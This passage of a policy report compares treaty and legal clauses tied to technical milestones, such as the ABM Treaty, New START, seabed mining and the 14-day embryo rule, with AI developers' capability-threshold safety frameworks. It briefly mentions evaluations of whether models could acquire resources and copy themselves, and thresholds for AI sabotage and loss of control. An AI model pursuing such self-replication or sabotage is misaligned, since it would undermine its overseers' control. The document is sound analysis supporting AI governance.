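- Scientists may continue to make individual mirror proteins and strands of mirror DNA or RNA, and to study synthetic cells of ordinary handedness.
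- Governments should consider monitoring purchases of the building blocks and short strands from which longer mirror DNA or RNA can be made.
- Nobody should produce a complete mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell.
- Nobody should do research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and funders should refuse to support it.

These stopping points come well before the dangerous capability because a rule that took effect only once the first mirror bacterium existed would probably be too late. Even if its makers designed it to depend on a nutrient not found in nature, it might evolve out of this dependence, and someone else could remove the safeguard fairly easily. Other laboratories could also copy the method. Under the proposal, anyone trying to make mirror bacteria would still face several difficult and expensive steps.

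In the terms used for AI rules, this is a pre-emptive ban with a release condition. It would last unless "compelling evidence" emerged that mirror life did not pose extraordinary dangers. Those who wanted to build mirror life would have to supply that evidence, which would be difficult because the decisive experiment requires the organism that the ban forbids. Researchers therefore need a safer substitute, as they do when testing whether an AI model can coach a novice through making a weapon. They can expose immune cells to individual mirror molecules, for example, but a reassuring result would not show how a whole bacterium would behave in a forest.

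Scientists disagree more about where research should stop than about whether to create mirror life. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes John Glass, one of the 38, saying that "pretty much everyone" opposes creating it, but reports that preventing it is proving difficult. One awkward case is the mirror ribosome. Cells use ribosomes to assemble proteins, and a mirror version could help chemists make long mirror proteins for drugs that the body does not quickly break down. It would also supply one of the hardest parts of a mirror cell to build. The *Science* proposal leaves the mirror ribosome's status unclear, since a ribosome is much more than a single molecule but much less than a full set of proteins.

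Researchers who work on mirror molecules object that stopping this early would give up medicines to prevent an organism that may be decades away. This prematurity objection is persuasive for individual molecules, which cannot reproduce and have clear medical uses. It is weaker for a complete mirror genome, which has few obvious uses apart from building a mirror organism. A mirror ribosome is a harder case because it could help produce medicines and could also help someone build a mirror organism. Deciding whether to prohibit it means weighing fairly likely medical benefits against a small or unknown contribution to a much larger danger.

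So far the restraint has been mainly voluntary. After the warning, researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Some of the signatories argued in Think Global Health that scientific self-restraint was not enough and that governments needed to turn it into lasting policy. In June 2026 scientists were still pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions, according to *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026), and in November Glickstein still described the policy discussions as emerging. Major funders may be able to prevent the work by refusing to support it while it requires large investments and major technical advances. Their refusal will offer less protection if the tools become cheap enough for a laboratory to proceed without their money.

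## What happened when treaties and laws tied a duty to a technical milestone?

The Biological Weapons Convention bans a purpose, so nobody has to decide whether a particular technology has arrived. Two arms-control treaties, a space treaty, an agreement on the seabed and British embryo law instead tied a duty to a milestone, such as the invention of a new kind of weapon or the point at which mining becomes practical. These cases show who declares that a milestone has been reached and what people do once it has.

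### Missile defences that nobody had invented

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 1972 to keep their defences against long-range missiles very small. Each feared that a country with a good defence might risk striking first, or that both would build ever more missiles to overcome the other's defences. Defences then used interceptor missiles, launchers and radars, but the negotiators knew that lasers or particle beams might one day do the same job. They addressed this possibility in Agreed Statement D, one of several understandings that accompanied the treaty.

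Under Statement D, if anyone created systems "based on other physical principles" that could replace interceptors, launchers or radars, specific limits on them "would be subject to discussion", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *ABM Treaty excerpts*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* describes this as an obligation to hold talks in the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body of the two governments. Statement D by itself required only consultation, but the rest of the treaty contained prohibitions. Article III allowed each side two fixed sites on land and ruled out all other deployment. Article V banned the development, testing and deployment of any system based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land vehicles.

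Neither government ever declared that it had created such a system. The dispute arose before that stage, when the United States wanted to start testing. In 1983 President Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme that included work on space-based lasers. On the usual reading of the treaty, Article V prohibited testing a laser weapon in orbit. In October 1985 Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, said that the treaty permitted such tests if the weapon worked on other physical principles.

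The new reading relied on Article II, which defined an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that the ban on testing in space covered only those three components. He reasoned that the negotiators would not have needed Statement D if the ban already covered lasers. Under this reading, the two governments would have to agree on limits before either deployed a space laser, but both could develop and test one freely.

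Defenders of the older reading answered that the word "currently" marked the list as a description of 1972 technology, and that the treaty defined a system by what it did. They said Statement D was still needed because Article V let each side develop and test fixed land-based systems. A laser at a fixed site could be tested lawfully, and the governments needed a way to deal with it before anyone deployed it. This answer is better because Statement D opens by giving its purpose as upholding the limits on deployment, so it was probably not meant to permit tests that another article forbids.

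The ban on testing survived mainly because of Congress. The Reagan administration said it would keep SDI within the older reading for the time being. Senator Sam Nunn rejected the new reading in March 1987 after studying the record, and Congress refused to pay for tests that only the new reading would allow. The research went ahead but did not achieve what its supporters had hoped, according to Wikipedia's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, and the government cut it back after Reagan left office. The Clinton administration returned to the older reading in 1993.

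Four years later the same phrase appeared in a plain prohibition. A joint statement by Clinton and Boris Yeltsin, printed in the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (1997), set out a planned agreement on defences against shorter-range missiles. Under it, neither side would develop, test or deploy space-based interceptors for this purpose, or substitutes for them based on other physical principles. That agreement never took effect. Although the negotiators had worried about lasers, the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 to build a defence that relied on ordinary interceptor missiles, which the treaty had fully covered from the start.

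### Mining the Moon

The UN General Assembly adopted the Moon Agreement on 5 December 1979. Article 11(5), as quoted in *UNISPACE +50* (2018), a paper from the International Institute of Space Law, commits the parties to set up an international regime for exploiting the Moon's resources "as such exploitation is about to become feasible". Setting the rules before mining starts makes sense, because companies that have already landed their machines will resist new ones. But it requires the parties to predict when exploitation will become feasible. A Soviet robot brought back lunar soil in 1970, so extraction was already feasible on a tiny scale when the clause was written, while a profitable mine may still be decades away. The agreement does not specify how close feasibility must be, or appoint anyone to decide. A third of the parties can request a conference to consider the question, if a majority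 of all the parties agrees.

The vagueness has hardly mattered, because so few states accepted the duty. The agreement came into force on 11 July 1984 after only five ratifications, by Austria, Chile, the Netherlands, the Philippines and Uruguay, according to the United Nations' *Agreement governing the activities of States on the moon* (1979). According to a United Nations paper from 2019, it had 18 ratifications, and most members of the UN's space committee had not joined. The United States, Russia and China are among those that never did.

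Article 11 also declares the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and calls for states to share their benefits equitably. American campaigners for space settlement warned that a company might spend a fortune reaching the Moon and then have other governments dictate its terms. Some thought the promise of a future regime amounted to a moratorium until the regime existed. American officials disagreed, but the text does not settle the matter. Several legal scholars have since called most of this criticism unjustified, and a state that joined would at least have had a say in the negotiations. But the clause left open both when the rule would start and what it would contain, so joining meant accepting terms that nobody had yet written. Karnofsky's rule for AI models leaves only the starting date open, so its likely burden is easier to judge in advance.

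States outside the agreement have made their own arrangements. A 2015 American law lets US companies own what they extract in space. NASA and its partners then adopted the Artemis Accords, a set of norms for their Moon programme. In *Exclusion or Sharing?*, O'Brien (2021) proposed a resource agreement under Article 11, arguing that developing space resources was becoming "more feasible". That phrase is close to the wording of the trigger, but the parties have not set up a regime.

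### New kinds of strategic arms

New START's consultation clause was much easier to trigger. A party that suspected a new kind of arm was emerging could raise it in the joint commission without proof and before the other side deployed the weapon. But the other side did not have to stop work or agree to count the weapon under the treaty's limits. According to a Carnegie Endowment study of what a successor treaty should contain, the clause had limited effect.

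The obvious occasion to use it came on 1 March 2018, when President Putin unveiled four unusual weapons (Carnegie Endowment, 2019). New START limited land-based intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched ballistic missiles and heavy bombers. Avangard, a hypersonic glider, is launched on an intercontinental missile, so the existing rules covered it, and Russia showed it to American inspectors in 2019. Kinzhal is a ballistic missile launched from an aircraft. Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile and Poseidon a nuclear-powered underwater drone, and neither falls into a category the treaty limited. In a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Melamed and Rusten had to consider six new Russian systems separately to work out whether and how the treaty might apply.

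When New START was about to expire, specialists still disagreed about whether it covered Burevestnik. Trezza (2025) argued that it did, because the missile has a theoretically unlimited range and would probably carry a nuclear warhead. *Lamentations for the New START Treaty are immaterial*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), called Burevestnik and Poseidon "definitely strategic in nature" but held that the treaty did not cover them. PRIO's view fits the text better. The limits applied only to particular types of missile and bomber, even if other weapons could carry a warhead across an ocean, and the treaty had a clause on new kinds of arms because weapons outside those types might appear.

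Nobody could give a binding answer, because the commission could act only if both governments agreed, and Russia postponed the meeting due in Cairo in November 2022 (UIAMP, *The Potential Extension of New START*). Russia suspended its implementation of New START three months later. In September 2025 it offered to keep observing the central limits for a year after the treaty expired, but the United States did not respond (Arms Control Association, *New START at a Glance*). Putin then announced successful tests of Burevestnik and Poseidon in late October 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

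The treaty ended before either weapon was ready to add much to Russia's forces. Carnegie's analysts had predicted in 2019 that Russia was unlikely to deploy them during the treaty's lifetime, and Trezza still described Burevestnik as not yet operational in November 2025. The clause failed even though almost eight years passed between Putin's speech and the treaty's expiry, ample time to agree on how to count the weapons if both governments had wanted to.

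### The two-year rule for seabed mining

Governments wrote the seabed clause to prevent delay, not to prevent mining. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the seabed beyond national jurisdiction is the common heritage of humankind, and companies from member states may mine it only with a contract from the International Seabed Authority (ISA). The companies mainly want nodules, lumps of rock containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. When governments revised the system in the United Nations' *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI*, commercial mining was already far behind expectations, so they told the ISA to write its rules gradually, taking into account "the likely pace of activities".

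They also protected states that might not want to wait. A state whose company intends to apply for a mining contract can ask the ISA's Council, its 36-member executive body, to finish the rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline, it must still consider any pending application. Mining could then go ahead under whatever rules existed at the time, according to Engineering News' *Pacific island of Nauru sets two-year deadline for deep-sea mining rules*.

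Nauru made such a request on 25 June 2021 on behalf of Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. The request took effect on 9 July, according to the Research Institute for Sustainability (2022). Nauru only had to give notice that its company intended to apply, without showing that anyone was technically ready to mine. This made the trigger easy to observe, but it also let an interested party activate it easily.

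IISD, a sustainable development institute, reported that the deadline passed on 9 July 2023 without any rules. Less than two weeks later, the International Seabed Authority (2023) published a decision in which its Council reiterated that nobody should mine commercially until the rules were in place. The Council also set a new target of July 2025, according to e-mc2.gr's *Nations Denounce Deep Sea Mining Company’s Bid to Exploit Metals*, but missed it, and failed to finish again in July 2026. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reported that negotiations would resume in March 2027. Negotiators had not settled how to share the profits, or whether the rules should cover only nodules or also deposits on seamounts and around hydrothermal vents.

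Missing the deadline did not open the seabed to mining. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), many companies with exploration contracts have spent much less than they planned, which they blame on the lack of rules. By the end of that session, 46 countries wanted a moratorium or a precautionary pause. The unfinished regulations have so far had some of the effect of a ban, though the members never agreed to one.

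The Metals Company sought permission to mine by another route. The United States has not joined the convention, and a 1980 American law allows its ocean agency, NOAA, to license mining in international waters. In March 2025 the company's American subsidiary announced that it would apply to NOAA, and it sought permits for many of the areas its sister companies were exploring under ISA contracts. The ISA opened an inquiry into whether those companies were still meeting their obligations. NORI and another subsidiary challenged the inquiry before the Seabed Disputes Chamber. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) calls the case the chamber's first contentious proceedings. In July 2026 the chamber let the inquiry continue but told the ISA to respect the companies' right to due process. That month the ISA also extended NORI's exploration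 contract by five years, after finding that NORI met all the criteria for renewal.

NOAA has certified The Metals Company's exploration application, and two conservation groups challenged the certification in court on 30 September, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The company expected NOAA to decide on its exploration licence and commercial permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Mathlouthi (2026) argues in *The plume carries no flag* that customary law would still oblige the United States to prevent pollution and to assess the environmental impact beforehand. If so, the mining would have to meet certain standards but could go ahead without the International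 Seabed Authority (ISA).

### Fourteen days in a dish

British law on embryo research includes a prohibition known as the 14-day rule. After the first IVF baby was born in 1978, the government asked a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider what scientists should be allowed to do with human embryos. The committee's 1984 report was the first to propose the rule, according to *Human embryo research*, an article by the law firm Bristows. At about two weeks, an embryo begins to form the primitive streak, a band of cells around which the body takes shape. According to The Verge Today, supporters of the rule see this as the point when an embryo can no longer split into twins and is on its way to becoming one distinct person.

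Parliament adopted the limit in 1990, as 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever comes first. Warnock admitted that the exact number was somewhat arbitrary but wanted one simple to enforce. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes her explanation that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records."

No laboratory at the time could keep a human embryo alive for nearly that long. The limit was formally a pre-emptive ban, since it applied at once. But like a limit on training compute set well above the largest existing run, it didn't require anyone to change their work until the capability arrived. It would then restrict research without another decision by Parliament.

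In 2016 groups at Cambridge University and at Rockefeller University in New York kept embryos growing for about 13 days, and both ended their experiments to stay within the limit. Exceeding it would have been a crime in Britain, but in the United States it was only a scientific guideline. The bioethicist Insoo Hyun and two colleagues immediately called for a review of the rule.

Many similar calls followed. Scientists hope that studying older embryos will help explain miscarriage and congenital disorders. They know little about the period from 14 to 28 days, but from about 28 days they can study tissue donated after abortions. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a 28-day limit in 2023, and the British regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), did the same the following year, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research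 limit to 28 days*. The HFEA noted that researchers were increasingly able to sustain embryos beyond 14 days. BioNews' *NCOB director calls for modernisation of embryo and fertility research regulations* reports that Danielle Hamm, director of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, warned that Britain risked "falling behind" in fertility research if its regulations did not keep up.

Supporters of the limit can reply that better laboratory methods have not changed the embryo, so if the primitive streak mattered morally in 1984, it matters just as much now. This is a good answer to anyone who accepted the rule because of the streak, but it is less persuasive to those who accepted 14 days as a compromise, because the limit hardly restricted scientists until 2016 and now rules out work they could do.

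The 14-day rule has weakened in professional guidelines, which are easier to change than law. On 26 May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research relaxed the limit in its guidelines, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *International guidance limiting human embryo research to 14 days has been relaxed* (2021). The society recommended that reviewers consider longer experiments case by case, without setting a new limit. The British limit, which only Parliament can change, was still in force in 2026. The Nuffield Council was conducting a major review, and in February it announced a summit at which more than 100 members of the public would discuss the rule, according to its *Citizens’ Summit to explore public views on future of the ‘14-day rule’* (2026).

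New technology may also make the limit less relevant. Researchers can now assemble embryo models from stem cells, which PoliticsHome lists among the developments since Parliament wrote the law. These models do not come from a fertilised egg, so the 14 days cannot be counted from fertilisation.

### Talking, writing rules and stopping

| Clause | Duty at the milestone | Was the milestone measurable? | Result |
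|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty, Statement D | Discuss limits, while other articles banned most deployment and some testing | Partly: a working laser defence would be visible, but the parties disputed what the treaty covered | Nobody deployed such a system before the treaty ended |
| Moon Agreement, Article 11(5) | Set up a regime | No | No regime, and few members |
| New START, Article V | Discuss the weapon if either side raised it | No, but a party's belief was enough | Russia tested the weapons, and the treaty expired |
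| Seabed two-year rule | Finish the rules within two years | Yes: a dated request | The ISA missed the deadline, and one company turned to US law |
| 14-day embryo limit | Stop the experiment | Yes: days since fertilisation | Scientists stopped in 2016, and the British limit remains in force |

Only the embryo limit stopped people from doing something they had just become able to do. The ABM Treaty's ban on testing in space also came under pressure, but from a programme that was still far from a working weapon.

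Governments tend to choose consultation clauses when they cannot agree on a ban, and the same disagreement is likely to ruin the talks later, so the type of clause does not fully explain the failure. A stricter clause in New START might have restrained Russia, or it might have kept one of the parties from signing. The embryo limit was also easier to maintain because it applied within one country to scientists who needed a licence, and none of them risked a military disadvantage by stopping.

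A measurable milestone helps, but it does not ensure that anyone will do what the clause requires. The ISA missed its two-year deadline even though it was as easy to check as the conditions behind the 1936 naval limits or automatic budget cuts. Its members could not agree on the rules and faced no penalty for being late. A scientist can follow the 14-day limit on embryo research without negotiating anything. Warnock's committee also found a number close to what people cared about, the start of an individual human body. An equally good threshold for AI will be hard to find, since measuring how far a model can help a novice make a weapon is much harder than counting days.

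The clauses also differed in what the law allowed during a deadlock. Russia could keep developing Burevestnik while the two governments disagreed about it. Under the ABM Treaty, a new kind of defence could not have been deployed during a deadlock over it. The seabed rule favoured mining if the Council was late, but the Council declared that mining should wait. British scientists must stop at 14 days unless Parliament decides otherwise, so people who want longer experiments have to persuade Parliament first. A conditional prohibition can put the same burden on those who want to go ahead, but only if the parties agree on the restriction itself before the milestone is reached.

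## What have AI developers promised to do at capability thresholds?

AI developers' if-then commitments grew out of the work of METR, which was still called ARC Evals in 2023. Its researchers had tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude to see whether the models could acquire money and computers and copy themselves without human help. The models could not, but this left open what a developer should do if a later model could. In September 2023 the group proposed that each developer publish a "responsible scaling policy" stating which capabilities it could handle safely with its existing protections, and under what conditions it would stop deploying or building more capable models until its protections improved.

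Anthropic adopted the first such policy on 19 September 2023. Anthropic (2026) described it as an attempt to deal with risks that did not yet exist but could emerge rapidly. The company hoped the policy would make its staff treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model, rivals would introduce similar policies, and such policies might eventually shape the law.

### How the first policy worked

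Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels of American laboratories, which handle more dangerous germs under stricter rules. The policy had four steps:

1. Anthropic defined levels of capability. ASL-1 covered systems that posed no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. The company placed its own chatbots at ASL-2, because any dangerous information they gave was unreliable or no better than what a search engine offered. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed a low level of ability to act autonomously.
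2. Each level had its own safeguards, some to stop outsiders from stealing the model's weights and others to stop users from misusing it.
3. Anthropic tested its models for signs of the next level after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, and at least every three months.
4. If the safeguards were not ready in time, Anthropic would pause development and deployment, as GovAI explain.

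Anthropic also wanted its tests to give warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous level. If a model with effective compute E passed the tests, the dangerous level should be above 6E. Anthropic would test again at 4E, so it should not have been able to train past the threshold between tests. This works only if the tests can measure a sixfold gap, and Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that its techniques could not predict the gap with confidence (Anthropic, 2026).

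The company dropped the figure that month. It also stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead required its staff to make the case that a model was far enough from each threshold, so an inconclusive test now counted against the model.

Anthropic's 2023 policy described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because the company did not know which safeguards such models would need. It planned to define those levels as models improved. The Moon Agreement had a similar gap, but in this case Anthropic would write the missing rules as well as have to obey them.

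### The escape clause

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions substantially in "a situation of extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, developing AI so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe unless stopped. The exception applied only if AI would help with the defence. Anthropic would have to consult governments first and, as far as possible, make its case in public.

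The October 2024 version contained a much broader clause, which allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and argue for regulation to the US government.

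The first clause might never have applied, but the second could apply in an ordinary commercial race as soon as one careless competitor caught up, which is when a company is under most pressure to abandon a pause. Yet Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened by describing itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and did not mention the exception there.

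### Other developers and the Seoul promise

In autumn 2023 the British government asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park. That December, OpenAI published a trial version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which rated models from low to critical in four areas of risk. With safeguards in place, a model had to be rated medium or lower for OpenAI to deploy it, and high or lower for OpenAI to continue developing it. Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. If a model approached one of its "critical capability levels" before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or take additional precautions.

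A few days later, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu AI. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable without adequate safeguards. It promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below these thresholds. The companies had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their frameworks.

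The Seoul promise is stronger than most of the treaty clauses on future weapons because it requires signatories to stop rather than just talk. But each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them, and there is no penalty for breaking the commitments. The thresholds also concern risk rather than capability, so a developer can build a model that could help someone make a biological weapon and still argue that it is below the threshold because its safeguards would stop such a user.

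### What the frameworks require

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the clearest sequence of restrictions. It sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches High in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI may not deploy it externally until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. If it reaches High in self-improvement, OpenAI only has to strengthen security. If a model reaches Critical in any area, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

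The restrictions therefore become more severe as the danger rises, which is sensible, but the strictest rule had no settled release condition. In April 2025 OpenAI had not written the Critical standard and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's post, called the new structure more sensible than the old one but said the document "isn't much of a commitment" because it did not state how much assurance the safeguards must provide.

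OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company would revise the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated a model, GPT-6 Astra, Critical for the first time, still using the 2025 definition. The company released the model on 3 September with stronger protections. At the end of that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. The company was still working on a framework to codify this.

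Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July and was still the current version on 2 December, according to the company's policy page. It has four capability thresholds:

- helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons;
- replacing the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones;
- AI systems with enough access and ability to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely;
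- automating research and development, with AI research as the main test.

Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. For each threshold, it lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. At the first threshold, for example, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. It thinks all developers should provide "a strong argument" that their models will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it.

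Since its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic has promised to delay development and deployment only for models that cross the AI R&D threshold, and only in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong safety argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

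This reverses the old escape clause. Anthropic previously had to pause unless a rival was acting recklessly, but now it must pause only if it has good evidence about its rivals. If a careless competitor is close behind, or if nobody can tell how careful the competitor is, the policy does not require a delay. A delay in that situation would also hurt Anthropic most and, by its own reasoning, achieve least. The company may still stop voluntarily. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

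OpenAI also has an escape clause, but it is narrower. OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protections. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. The last condition keeps OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but how far its standards can fall still depends on what the least careful company does.

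The third version of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, relied mainly on controlling releases. Once a model reached a critical capability level, Google would make it generally available only after an internal body had accepted a safety case, a structured argument that the risk was acceptable. For AI research capabilities, Google extended these reviews to large-scale use inside the company. It also added a level for harmful manipulation, which covered models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework five months earlier, arguing that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions.

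Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 based its thresholds on outcomes. Meta said it would not release a model that significantly helped someone carry out one of the framework's catastrophic scenarios, and would stop developing a model that uniquely enabled one. The condition for stopping development is hard to meet, because Meta's model might not count as uniquely enabling a scenario if a rival's model had the same ability.

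Chinese developers have made fewer promises of this kind. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance. These covered testing, security and transparency but set no capability thresholds. The closest Chinese equivalent to the Western frameworks is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, published in July 2025 by Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing. It uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines for intolerable risks. It is a model for other developers to adopt, so it does not bind DeepSeek or Alibaba.

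| Framework | Capabilities covered | What leads to added safeguards | What stops deployment | What stops development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Each threshold | The AI R&D threshold, if Anthropic has a clear lead or its rivals are demonstrably careful | The same |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | High | High in biology or cybersecurity, until safeguards suffice | Critical, until safeguards suffice |
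| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, loss of control | Each critical capability level | A critical capability level, until an internal body accepts the safety case | No equally explicit rule |
| Meta, February 2025 | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | High | High | Critical |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, July 2025 | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, loss of control | Yellow line | Red line | Red line |

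Every framework in the table covers biological weapons, but the developers disagree about most of the other dangers and about when to stop development. For example, OpenAI would have to halt development if a model could plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack by itself, but that ability alone would not cross any of Anthropic's thresholds.

Each developer makes the final decision itself. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders may reject its advice. A board committee oversees the leaders. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board.

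### A pause with a condition, or weak risk management?

People who worried about advanced AI disagreed about these policies from the start. Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger defended them in October 2023 in *RSPs are pauses done right*. Hubinger argued that campaigners for an immediate pause had not explained what would allow development to resume. Under a responsible scaling policy, a capability test would start the pause and adequate safeguards would end it. Hubinger also argued that companies could accept such a rule more easily than an immediate halt, and that governments could later make it compulsory.

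Siméon Campos, who runs the French nonprofit SaferAI, replied the same month in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. In industries such as nuclear power, a company first decides what probability of an accident of a given severity it will accept, then looks for everything that could cause one, and sets its limits accordingly. Anthropic had not stated what probability of catastrophe it would accept, and Campos argued that without that figure outsiders could not tell whether its thresholds were in the right place. He also thought the name was misleading because it implied that scaling was responsible, and he wanted companies to call the policies voluntary safety commitments.

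Paul Christiano, who founded the research centre where METR began, thought that a very good policy, properly carried out, might reduce the risk perhaps tenfold. But he thought developers would still need regulation, and that a worldwide, enforced pause that included computer hardware would reduce the risk further.

Hubinger and Campos disagreed partly because they were making different comparisons. A conditional pause looks good compared with a race without rules, but poor compared with the safety rules for a nuclear reactor. Hubinger was right that a pause needs a condition for ending it, but "adequate safeguards" works only if someone can say what counts as adequate, so Campos's objection is a problem for Hubinger's argument too. A numerical risk limit would not solve this on its own, because nobody has a reliable way to estimate the probability that a new model will cause a catastrophe.

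SaferAI later turned this criticism into a scoring system. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies, none of them Chinese, against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its own decisions. The assessors gave a reason and supporting quotations for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

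The gap between that figure and the median suggests that most companies could improve their frameworks by adopting practices already in use elsewhere. The room for improvement was greatest in governance, where the best existing practices combined would have earned 75 per cent and the median was 20. It was smallest in risk analysis, which includes setting thresholds, where the best practices combined would have earned only 39 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, two years after Campos complained about this. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including pauses, and left it unclear who had the final say.

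The criteria behind these scores come from an earlier paper by Campos and others, who took them from industries with decades of experience. Stelling and colleagues accept that low marks may be natural in such a young field. They scored companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a careful company with a short document would score badly. Anthropic's score predates the 2026 rewrite of its document.

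The wording of the frameworks has nevertheless begun to matter in law. California can now fine large developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. Regulators could more easily show a violation if a developer had promised to stop at a precise threshold than if it had said only that it "may consider" stopping. Unless the law also sets out the minimum that frameworks must contain, it may favor developers that make vaguer promises.

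## How can a trigger be specified?

A regulator can enforce a promise to stop at a threshold only if everyone can tell where the threshold is. Drafters can choose from at least six kinds of trigger: the compute used to train a model, a score on a standard test, a capability described in words, an estimate of risk, a real accident or attack, and the judgement of a panel. A good trigger tracks the danger closely, is easy to measure and hard to game, and gives people time to act. None of the six does all of this well, and the ones easiest to measure tend to track the danger worst.

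### Training compute

A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it begins, so a compute limit can block a dangerous model before it is trained. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) prefer compute partly for this reason in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a proposal co-written by a member of the campaign group PauseAI. They also argue that compute is an objective measure, whereas tests for dangerous capabilities can miss dangers that nobody has thought of. They thought other measures, such as how fast chips exchange data, were too complex and variable to give a clear signal.

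The main weakness of a compute limit is that developers keep learning to do more with less. Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, and that better algorithms cut the requirement to a third each year. After *t* years the capability takes:

*10^26 ÷ 3^t FLOP*

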